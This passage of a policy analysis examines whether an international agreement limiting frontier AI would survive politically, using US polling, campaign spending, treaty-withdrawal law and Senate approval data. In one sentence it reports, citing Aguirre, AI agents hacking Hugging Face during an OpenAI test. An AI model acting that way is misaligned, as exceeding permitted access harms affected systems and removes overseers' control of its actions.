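Officials' stated reasons may not be their real motives, particularly when defending independence sounds better than defending profits. With that caveat, the main setbacks look roughly like this.

| Setback | Sovereignty | Commerce or rivalry | Doubts about the text or the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal in Paris | Minor | Main cause | Some |
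| British refusal in Paris | None stated | Possibly some, to stay close to Washington | Main cause |
| Refocusing of the US safety institute | Some | Main cause | Some |
| US vote against the UN panel | Main cause | Some | Little |
| US rejection of global controls in September 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| China's failure to endorse binding measures | Unclear | Probably the main cause | Unclear |

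The Trump administration mostly objects to regulation itself, since it would also reject the same rules as domestic law. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The administration would hardly accept binding limits from the UN that it will not impose on its own companies.

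Some evidence points the other way. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this case. The administration will evidently restrict a model when it can choose the target, the timing and the terms. It wants to keep that discretion, and an international rule would remove it whether or not Congress had approved the same rule at home.

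The sovereignty objection has so far done more harm to institutions than to limits on AI. It turned a consensus on the UN panel into a contested vote, and it has made a strong international agency hard to propose in any forum where the United States must agree. A large majority of states have still set up UN bodies without American support. But General Assembly votes are a poor measure of control over AI, since the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has another 15%, according to the UN panel.

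## Would voters, parties and companies undermine an AI agreement or defend it?

Most Americans want stricter rules on AI. In November 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A limit on frontier AI would therefore start with far more public support than the migration compact had. But few voters rank AI among their main concerns, many also want to stay ahead of China, and some of the people who would lose most from a limit already spend heavily on elections.

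### Who pays for a limit, and who notices the benefit

The migration compact imposed costs on hardly anyone, and its opponents were mostly parties and activists seeking support. A limit on AI training would impose real costs on a small group that can afford lobbyists.

| | Migration compact | Limit on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Almost nobody directly | AI companies, their investors, chip makers and some construction workers |
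| Who gains | Migrants, many of whom cannot vote where they live, and governments that cooperate | Nearly everyone, if the danger is real |
| What voters see of the gains | Very little | Nothing, if the limit works |
| Who can organize against it | Far-right activists and parties | Wealthy investors and companies, and politicians worried about China |
| Who can organize for it | Governments, which mostly kept quiet | Safety groups, some unions and at least one leading AI company |

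AI also divides the parties much less than migration does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans answered "about the same", compared with 7% and 6% on immigration. Neither party is strongly associated with the issue yet, so either could still turn against an agreement.

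Populists also have a different elite to attack. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". Opponents of the migration compact directed that feeling at the UN, but on AI, voters tend to direct it at technology executives. A politician could present an international limit as a way to take back control from those executives.

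The benefits of a limit are hard to campaign on, though. Suppose a limit removes a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Voters would see a decade without a catastrophe, but that was 95% likely anyway, so they could not tell whether the limit mattered. They would know what they had given up, because companies would describe the products they were not allowed to build. After a few quiet years, opponents can argue that the danger was never real, while the officials who remember why they signed begin to retire.

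Some evidence suggests that support would fade in this way. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. A successful limit that made AI seem less dangerous would probably weaken that preference. They compare AI to nuclear energy, on which public opinion has reacted strongly to particular events. A serious AI accident could revive support for the limit.

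Some harms from AI will stay visible. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cites a survey in which 81% of economists expected AI to add to inflation over the coming year, through demand for memory chips, electricity and construction workers. Higher prices may keep voters hostile to the industry. But a limit on the largest training runs would do little about the data centers that run existing models, so voters who expected lower bills might decide the agreement had failed.

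### What people tell pollsters

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They found strong support in every country for the statement that "AI requires regulation". They then showed each person pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large.

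That smaller preference came from five of the countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, so the publics of the two pivotal states were the least interested in international rules. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so attitudes to a limit on training AI could differ.

In US surveys, support for an AI policy depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. But when the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, the ban won by 63% to 17%. The wording helped the standards, because that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. International coordination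 had less support than the domestic rules, with 55% in favor and 26% against. That question was about working with allies rather than China.

People are also willing to accept rules after hearing the arguments against them. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. The participants read arguments on both sides, including that restraint could give enemies an advantage. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60 to 64% found the opposing arguments convincing. Even so, 74% wanted the United States to work for the treaty and for an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% the year before. This is the best evidence that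 Americans would accept an international body with real powers over AI, but it covers only one kind of weapon.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Support was weaker among Republicans, but more of them favored the rules than opposed them. An earlier survey by the same firm found that most voters also wanted to keep the US lead and slow China down. A politician attacking an agreement could appeal to that preference.

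An older poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project suggests that such reminders work. After pollsters raised the threat of China leading the world in AI, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points, but only to 33%. The pollsters had asked the same people twice, which may have prompted some to change their answers.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who worried more about Chinese dominance were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but no more likely to trust a multinational partnership. The question did not say which countries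 would belong to a multinational partnership, so some people may have imagined one made up only of allies.

The parties agree on domestic safeguards but differ more on questions that mention national leadership or China. The table includes figures from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
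|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| The US should seek a treaty against autonomous weapons, with an enforcement agency | 77% | 75% | Program for Public Consultation |
| The US should coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55% | 49% | AI Policy Institute |
| It is extremely or very important that the US leads in AI | 34% | 54% | Pew Research Center |
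| China's Communist Party would not comply with limits on AI | 66% | 82% | America's New Majority Project |

People who fear AI do not always want to restrain it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, found that those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that people who think a technology is dangerous do not want their enemies to be the only ones who have it.

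None of these surveys varied the terms of a treaty limiting frontier AI, such as whether foreign inspectors could enter American data centers.

### An election about data centers

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and commentators still disagree about how much AI affected the result. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the Newsweek panel that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, but in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor.

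Both results can be right, because a voter can have several major concerns but only one main one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that anger about data centers also added to anger about prices, since voters mainly worried about electricity costs. Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this may be because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's conclusion is the more convincing explanation of the national result, since the president's party was unpopular on almost everything.

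The results of the local votes were clearer. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. In Congress, however, the parties differ sharply on data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but they were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

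Neither result is much evidence of how voters would treat an international agreement, because a training limit in a legal text is less tangible to them than a large data center that may raise their bills. If AI is the main issue for only a few percent of voters, a president who left an AI agreement might lose very little support, even if most people disapproved of leaving. This lack of political consequences is a more serious problem for durability than hostile public opinion.

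### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors are politically divided. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, which are campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Of that total, groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million.

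Leading the Future is the main network favoring light AI regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave the same amount. The network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In South Carolina it spent at least $3.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes a rival network, Public First, calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

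Public First, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, had mixed results of its own. It backed candidates from both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. Two other groups attack candidates they see as close to the industry, and all 11 of their targets lost. Gage warns against reading much into this, since most of the targets were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The same caution applies to the industry's defeats.

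These groups could matter more to an agreement than public opinion does, because they keep working when voters have lost interest. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028, when Americans elect their next president. A group like this could threaten an agreement by finding one candidate who will promise to leave it, without having to persuade the country that the agreement is bad.

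Companies could also have reasons to defend an agreement. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* notes that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined it. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar remark about slowing down. A company that holds back while its competitors keep going puts itself at a disadvantage, and an international limit would remove much of that disadvantage. Both statements depend on everyone else taking part, so the same companies might demand to be released from the limit as soon as they suspected a competitor of cheating.

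### Splits on the right

Republicans disagree among themselves about AI. Gage distinguishes the "Tech Right", which wants few rules and a single federal law that overrides state laws, from "MAGA populists", who distrust large technology companies. The populists had no super PAC of their own in 2026, but their voters helped defeat proposed data centers. A Republican president could find support among them for a limit on AI, though they might dislike any international body that enforced it.

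The Trump administration is divided too. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reports that the Commerce Department and the White House science office were competing for control of AI policy. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". Officials were also debating an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms police themselves. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new regulator. Meanwhile, the administration planned to press G20 countries not to create new AI regulators.

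Rivalries between government departments can undo an agreement later, as happened when European interior ministries reopened the argument over the migration compact. The US Commerce Department regulates chip exports and runs the government's center for testing AI models, so it would have to carry out much of any deal. If negotiators left it out, its officials would have reason to resent the deal and the power to obstruct it.

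Hashim expects Congress to pass strong rules for frontier AI in early 2027, possibly including mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Trump would still have to sign the bill, which is far from certain. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks the opportunity will close once candidates start competing in the next primaries. If the bill becomes law, an international agreement with similar rules would cost American companies little extra. They would also gain little if the United States left the agreement, because the domestic law would still apply.

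### The case against an AI treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States would give up the most because it leads in AI. They expect rivals to use a pause to catch up or race ahead, and say governments tend to cheat when their security is at stake. In their view, inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because these need scarce or bulky components, but checking AI would require deep access to models, data and code, which competing countries are very unlikely to grant. They also object that people cannot agree on what "safe" means even within one country, and that limits on AI could restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

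The objection about losing the US lead is strongest against a limit that binds only the United States. If China accepted and kept the same limit, neither country could race ahead, though the leader would still give up more. To agree, an American president would have to believe that Chinese restraint was worth more than a lead of several months. Opponents can reasonably doubt that, and many voters already doubt that China would comply.

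Verification may be easier than McBride and Thierer suggest if the agreement limits only very large training runs. Inspectors could then count chips and measure computing power, without deciding which models are safe or what they may output. The United States and China have most of the relevant computing power, so inspectors would have relatively few places to check. But McBride and Thierer are right that training is becoming cheaper, so inspectors would have to check more places every year.

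Events have also made the dangers harder to dismiss than they were in January 2025. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) cites AI agents hacking Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls.

Another objection is that rules protect established companies, which can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot. This is a fair criticism of licensing but a weaker one of a cap on training compute, because small developers fall below the threshold and the leaders must wait while others catch up. Anthropic's donations will make the suspicion hard to dispel, since a company that funds campaigns for regulation may expect to do well under it.

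Opponents can also say that a treaty would put an unelected body above voters. They would be right if that body could lower the training threshold by itself. Supporters can answer that a few unelected company executives make these decisions now. That may be the better argument politically in a country as hostile to technology companies as the United States, but it does not show that voters could remove an international body any more easily than those executives.

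### When an agreement seems too weak

Opposition could also come from people who want much stricter rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (23 September 2026) reports on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban AI superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

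The official summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out its main provisions.

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The ban also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.
- Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place.
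- Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
- The United States would pursue international agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

The bill would therefore make an international agreement official US policy, but probably on terms that other countries would reject. Its definition is broad enough that a regulator might apply it to models already on sale. China is unlikely to accept that, as is France, which wants to build its own frontier models.

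An earlier bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed certain laws. According to Gizmodo, these would have to require government approval of AI systems before release and prevent job losses, higher electricity prices and damage to the climate. Few international agreements could satisfy a movement with such broad demands.

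Campaigners outside Congress already consider the diplomatic efforts insufficient. After European leaders called for AI to stay under human control, Aguirre welcomed their appeals but demanded licensing, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) demands a prohibition now, without waiting for "another warning shot".

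The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that most voters would accept something more moderate than a ban. Only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory standards. But voters preferred a ban to no rules by a wide margin, so a cap set too high to affect any existing company could lose public support if critics convinced voters that it amounted to having no rules.

Even a small group of dissatisfied supporters could determine whether the US Senate approves a treaty. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats. A treaty needs 67 votes if every senator is present, so 56 united Democrats would need 11 Republicans. If ten Democrats rejected the treaty as too weak, supporters would need 21. Any concession that won back those Democrats might lose Republican votes or China's agreement.

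Safety advocates cannot ignore the more radical critics. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that safety advocates need the wider anti-AI coalition because other issues will probably draw attention away from concerns about frontier AI. Advocates who defended a modest treaty against that coalition would risk losing the allies needed to protect the treaty later.

Once an agreement is in force, critics who think its limits are too weak are probably less dangerous to it than the industry's supporters, because they rarely want no limits at all. A president who shared their view would be more likely to demand stricter terms than to withdraw, though a threat to withdraw could still prompt the other pivotal state to withdraw first.

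### Parties and factions outside the United States

There is much less evidence on how parties elsewhere would treat an AI agreement. A member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the task force's 30 members focused on safety, and that everyone else was there to talk about growth. A government can thus lose interest in limits because it wants investment, even without populist pressure.

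Countries with no frontier AI companies have less to lose from a limit, so their politicians should find it harder to win votes by attacking one. But those politicians could complain that a limit locks in American and Chinese dominance. That argument might appeal to European parties that want technological independence, and to voters in India, where Lundgren and Tallberg found only a modest preference for safety over innovation. Parties in these countries could not destroy an agreement between the pivotal states, but they could keep their own countries from joining it or helping to enforce it.

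In China, opposition would have to come from inside the state or from powerful companies. The armed forces might resist inspections, and local officials might want to protect data centers they helped build. Outsiders would see little of such a dispute before the policy changed, so these are guesses about who would object.

Survey answers offer only slight evidence about Chinese support for a limit. Across the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. If the same is true of the people who influence policy in Beijing, they could support a limit less than the Chinese public does. The public would probably not resist a reversal either, since Chinese respondents favored national rules and their preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant.

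## Does approval by a legislature make an agreement last longer?

An agreement that has to outlast the leaders who signed it needs support beyond their parties, and leaders usually win and demonstrate that support through a vote in the legislature. In the United States, agreements that the Senate approved have lasted longer than those it never voted on. Scholars dispute how much of this difference Senate approval causes, and a later president can still withdraw from an agreement the Senate approved.

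### What happened to 7,966 American agreements

In US law, only agreements that go to the Senate are treaties, and other binding ones are executive agreements. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compared how long the two kinds last, using 7,966 US agreements from 1982 to 2012. About 5% were treaties.

The State Department publishes a yearly list of the agreements it considers in force, and Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. About a fifth had ended by 2012. Comparing average lifetimes would have been misleading, because nobody yet knew how long the other four-fifths would last. Medical researchers use survival analysis to handle the same problem when many patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each year, the method calculates what share of the agreements that had lasted until then ended in that year. A statistical model then estimates how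 much a feature such as Senate approval raises or lowers that yearly risk.

Treaties were clearly less likely to end than executive agreements, even after Nyarko accounted for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's support in the Senate. In the conclusion of an earlier draft, Nyarko writes that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 15% chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. These figures appear to be sums of the yearly risks, which overstate the probability when the risk is high. Elsewhere the draft gives 14% and 40%, the probabilities that sums of 0.15 and 0.5 imply.

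If the risk is spread evenly over the 30 years, a treaty has about a 0.5% chance of ending each year (14% in total) and an executive agreement about 1.7% (40% in total). At those rates, a treaty would have roughly a 90% chance of lasting 20 years and an executive agreement about 71%. A limit on AI training would be an atypical agreement, however. Treaties made up 94% of the extradition agreements in the data but only 1% of the defense agreements, so there is little direct evidence on how Senate approval affects the survival of security deals.

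### Does the Senate make agreements last, or get the lasting ones?

Senate approval might itself protect an agreement. A president who needs 67 votes almost always has to win over part of the other party, and those senators then have some reason to defend the agreement. But presidents may seek Senate approval mainly for agreements they already expect to last. In that case, approved agreements would tend to last longer even if the vote did nothing to protect them.

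Nyarko favors a version of the second explanation, in which a president who is not serious about a promise will avoid a politically difficult Senate vote, so foreign governments can take the choice of a treaty as a sign of commitment. If so, treaties should have the biggest advantage in durability when Senate votes are hardest to get. In the draft, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 73% lower than an executive agreement's when the president had weak support in the Senate, and 69% lower when support was strong. The difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary. The choice of a treaty is also a sign only of the signing president's intentions, so foreign governments can learn little from it about a successor who campaigned against the agreement.

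Presidents do not always decide whether to make an agreement a treaty, either. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that senators sometimes insist on a treaty, as they did for the arms reduction agreement that Putin had wanted to be binding. They may insist because they hope to defeat the agreement, or because they expect it to have large effects. Its long life would then be a by-product of its importance.

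A more basic objection is that many executive agreements were never meant to last. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of US food aid to Taiwan, for which the two governments made four agreements in about a decade, each with new quantities and a slightly different list of goods. Nyarko's method would count each replacement as an ending, although the cooperation continued. In a sample of 76 US agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date.

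A fixed end date can make a demanding agreement possible. In 1962, coffee-exporting countries accepted quotas partly because they knew they could renegotiate them. Brazil's share later fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that these temporary agreements required more of the United States than the permanent treaty against racial discrimination did. An AI agreement whose training threshold needs frequent revision looks more like the coffee agreements. But at every renewal, a hostile government can end the agreement by doing nothing.

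Swaine adds that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The United States or the other country may have withdrawn, or both may have agreed on something better. Agreements that everyone ignores, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", can also stay on the list for decades. Nyarko's result is therefore good evidence that treaties stay in force longer, but weak evidence that they survive backlash, because it does not separate hostile exits from other endings.

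### The price of a two-thirds vote

The data also leave out agreements that never took effect, and blocking agreements is how the Senate does the most damage. If every senator votes, 34 opponents can keep the United States out of a treaty. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it did not come to a vote. Later that year the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed. According to Nyarko's draft, the Senate approved only 19 treaties during Barack Obama's presidency. Obama made 524 executive agreements in his first term alone.

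A negotiator has to weigh the risk that the Senate won't approve a treaty against the longer life of treaties that are approved. Suppose Nyarko's estimates did apply to an AI agreement, with an 86% chance that a treaty would last 30 years and a 60% chance for an executive agreement. If the executive agreement was certain to take effect, the treaty would be the better choice only if the Senate was at least 70% likely to approve it (0.60 ÷ 0.86). Few people today would think a treaty limiting AI had that good a chance of approval.

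A middle route, the congressional-executive agreement, needs simple majorities in both houses. Congress usually authorizes such agreements in advance through a general law, but it can also vote on a finished text, as it did in 1993 for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). NAFTA passed the Senate by 61 to 38, the same vote by which the disabilities convention later failed as a treaty. It lasted 26 years, surviving Donald Trump's threats to leave, until a renegotiated version replaced it.

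Congress considered NAFTA under a "fast track" procedure that limited debate and ruled out amendments. Under the Senate's ordinary rules, opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The table assumes Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and vote together.

| Route | House of Representatives | Senate | Republican senators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No vote | 67 votes | 11 |
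| Law under ordinary rules | Simple majority | 60 votes to end debate, then a simple majority | 4 |
| Law under a fast-track procedure | Simple majority | Simple majority | None |

Fast track is harder to use than it looks, because Congress would first have to pass a law creating the procedure for AI agreements, and that law would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The next Republican president would also be likely to target an agreement that had passed with almost no Republican votes.

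Congress used the middle route for arms control in 1972, when it approved the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. The Senate insisted that the second agreement be a treaty, and that treaty never came to a vote.

Lawyers disagree about whether a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement is harder to undo. Some argue that a congressional-executive agreement is more reliable because a president would have more trouble withdrawing from it without Congress. But most agreements of either kind contain withdrawal clauses, and Trump's Justice Department took the view that a president could use the one in NAFTA.

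### A president can usually leave alone

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how practice has changed. In 1798 Congress annulled four treaties with France. During the nineteenth century, presidents normally left treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In 1899 William McKinley became the first president to act alone when he withdrew from parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland. Acting alone became the norm during the twentieth century, and George W. Bush later left the ABM Treaty this way.

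The Supreme Court has had one chance to settle whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. In 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defense treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed Congress's consent. A district court agreed with them, but an appeals court sided with Carter.

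In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, voted to dismiss because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision, so the two branches were not yet in real conflict. Powell wrote that if Congress had acted, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the issue. Presidents have since treated the outcome as permission to end treaties on their own, although the Court never ruled on whether they can.

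In 2020 the Justice Department went further and claimed that the president alone has the power to leave treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. Congress had passed a law requiring 120 days' notice before any US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed member countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration withdrew without giving that notice. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

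### The law against leaving NATO

Three years later, in 2023, Congress went further and passed a law that forbids the president to suspend or end US participation in the alliance's founding treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. The 2023 law also bars the government from spending money on an unauthorized withdrawal. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the first and so far only law to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. Lawfare explains that the law's sponsors wanted to give Congress the strongest possible position in court.

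The law improves Congress's chances in court. It supplies the formal action that Powell found missing in 1979. American courts also give presidents the least leeway when they defy a statute, and a president who does so can win only by showing that Congress had no right to interfere. The Justice Department made that claim in a 2020 opinion, but the opinion does not bind the courts. Joe Biden signed the law without questioning its constitutionality, which may make the claim harder to sustain.

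Finding someone who can sue may be more difficult. A plaintiff must show a specific personal injury, and leaving a military alliance mostly affects the public as a whole. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal*, which summarizes a July 2026 meeting of lawyers and congressional staff, considers the possible plaintiffs. Americans who work directly for NATO could lose their jobs, but there may be fewer than a hundred of them. Defense contractors have a lot to lose but little wish to fight the administration. One house of Congress could vote to sue, but that is unlikely if the president's party controls both. An early version of the law would have set up a process for authorizing such a lawsuit, but negotiators had to drop that provision to save the rest of the law.

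Participants also discussed a theory, which no court has accepted, that 34 senators could sue by themselves over a president's unilateral withdrawal from a treaty. Under this theory, 34 senators should be able to keep the country in a treaty because 34 votes are enough to keep it out of one, and a president who withdraws unilaterally has cancelled their votes.

The 2023 law remains untested because no president has tried to leave NATO. In April 2026, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). In September, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that would make any withdrawal lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering an exit, according to Raufoglu's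 *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (2026). Its sponsors seem unwilling to rely on the 2023 law alone.

When Congress approves an AI agreement, it could add a similar restriction and authorize either house to sue. This would be worth doing because even a lawsuit that might fail makes leaving politically harder. But it could not make a president carry out the agreement in good faith. Brookings reports that European governments worry less about a formal US exit from NATO than about a president who leaves posts empty and blocks decisions. A president who disliked an AI agreement could similarly refuse to appoint inspectors.

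### When parliament has to approve an exit

Some countries require their legislature's consent to withdraw from an international agreement, as South Africa's failed attempt to leave the International Criminal Court showed. In January 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to start leaving the EU. Most members of Parliament had campaigned to stay, but few wanted to defy the referendum, so Parliament gave its approval within two months.

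Parliaments have also voted to leave treaties. Finland's parliament voted overwhelmingly to leave the landmine treaty, and Latvia's voted to leave the Istanbul Convention even though the president wanted to stay. Requiring parliament's consent to withdraw therefore protects an agreement from a leader acting alone, as happened in Turkey, but not from a parliamentary majority that has turned against it. In most parliamentary systems the government already has a majority, so the requirement matters most when a coalition is divided.

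Brookings describes the British ruling as an example of a "mirror principle", under which leaving a treaty should take as much legislative approval as joining it. Applying this principle strictly in the United States would let 34 senators keep the country in a treaty that everyone else wanted to leave. Opponents of an AI agreement would use that possibility against it. The NATO law avoids the problem by also allowing Congress to approve an exit through an ordinary act.

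Legislative approval would do little to make China's commitment last longer. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies China's important treaties, but the Communist Party controls it, so its vote would give the United States little independent assurance that China would keep the agreement.

### Putting the limit into domestic law

The British ruling depended on an act of Parliament that had made EU law part of British law. Ministers can normally withdraw from a treaty without Parliament's approval, but they cannot use that power to remove rights that Parliament has created. The act therefore gave Parliament a say over the exit that it would not otherwise have had.

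American statutes offer a different kind of protection because they can stay in force after the country leaves an agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that leaving NATO would not repeal the many laws that refer to the alliance, on matters such as export controls, military purchases and visas. Repealing them would take another act of Congress. If Congress wrote an AI agreement's cap on training compute into a statute, the cap would still bind American companies after a president left the agreement. China would then have less reason to abandon its own limits at once. Companies or universities that held rights under the statute might also be able to show that the exit harmed them in particular, as they would need to do to challenge it in court.

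However, a law can remain in place while its enforcement collapses. Suppose the statute required a license for every training run above the cap. A hostile president could appoint an agency head who granted every application, or leave the agency without enough staff to check compliance. Congress could make this harder by writing the cap into the law and letting states or private parties sue over violations. But a fixed cap would soon be out of date, and letting the agency adjust it would give the president's appointees more control.

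The choice between a treaty and a congressional-executive agreement also matters because many treaties need separate legislation before American courts and agencies can apply them. 67 senators could approve an AI treaty, and the House could then refuse to pass the law that carries it out. Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement and carry it out in the same act.

A domestic law also partly answers the objection that an agreement infringes on national sovereignty, since a country's own legislature made the rule and can change it. But a domestic law can just as easily entrench opposition to an agreement, as the 1999 American law on missile defense and the Iranian parliament's 2020 law on enrichment did.

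### Should parliament debate the text before it is final?

Legislatures usually see an agreement only after negotiators have finished, and can then only accept or reject it. This was one of the complaints about the migration compact. The Migration Policy Institute concludes that the dispute was partly about democratic accountability over nonbinding agreements. It recommends clearer political mandates and earlier engagement with civil society in future negotiations. A government could seek such a mandate by having parliament debate a draft.

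The compact's history cannot show whether a legislature's approval makes an agreement last longer, because no parliament voted early enough. The parliaments that voted on it, in Germany, Belgium, Estonia, Slovakia and Latvia, all did so after Austria had pulled out, at least four months after the text was final. By then legislators could no longer change the text, and the compact's opponents had been campaigning for weeks.

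An early debate would have removed the accusation of secrecy, which was the opponents' most credible complaint. It could also have brought out objections to particular clauses while there was still time to rewrite them. It would have helped less with parties that objected to migration itself. An early commitment also does not reliably hold a party to its position, as the reversals in Austria and Belgium showed.

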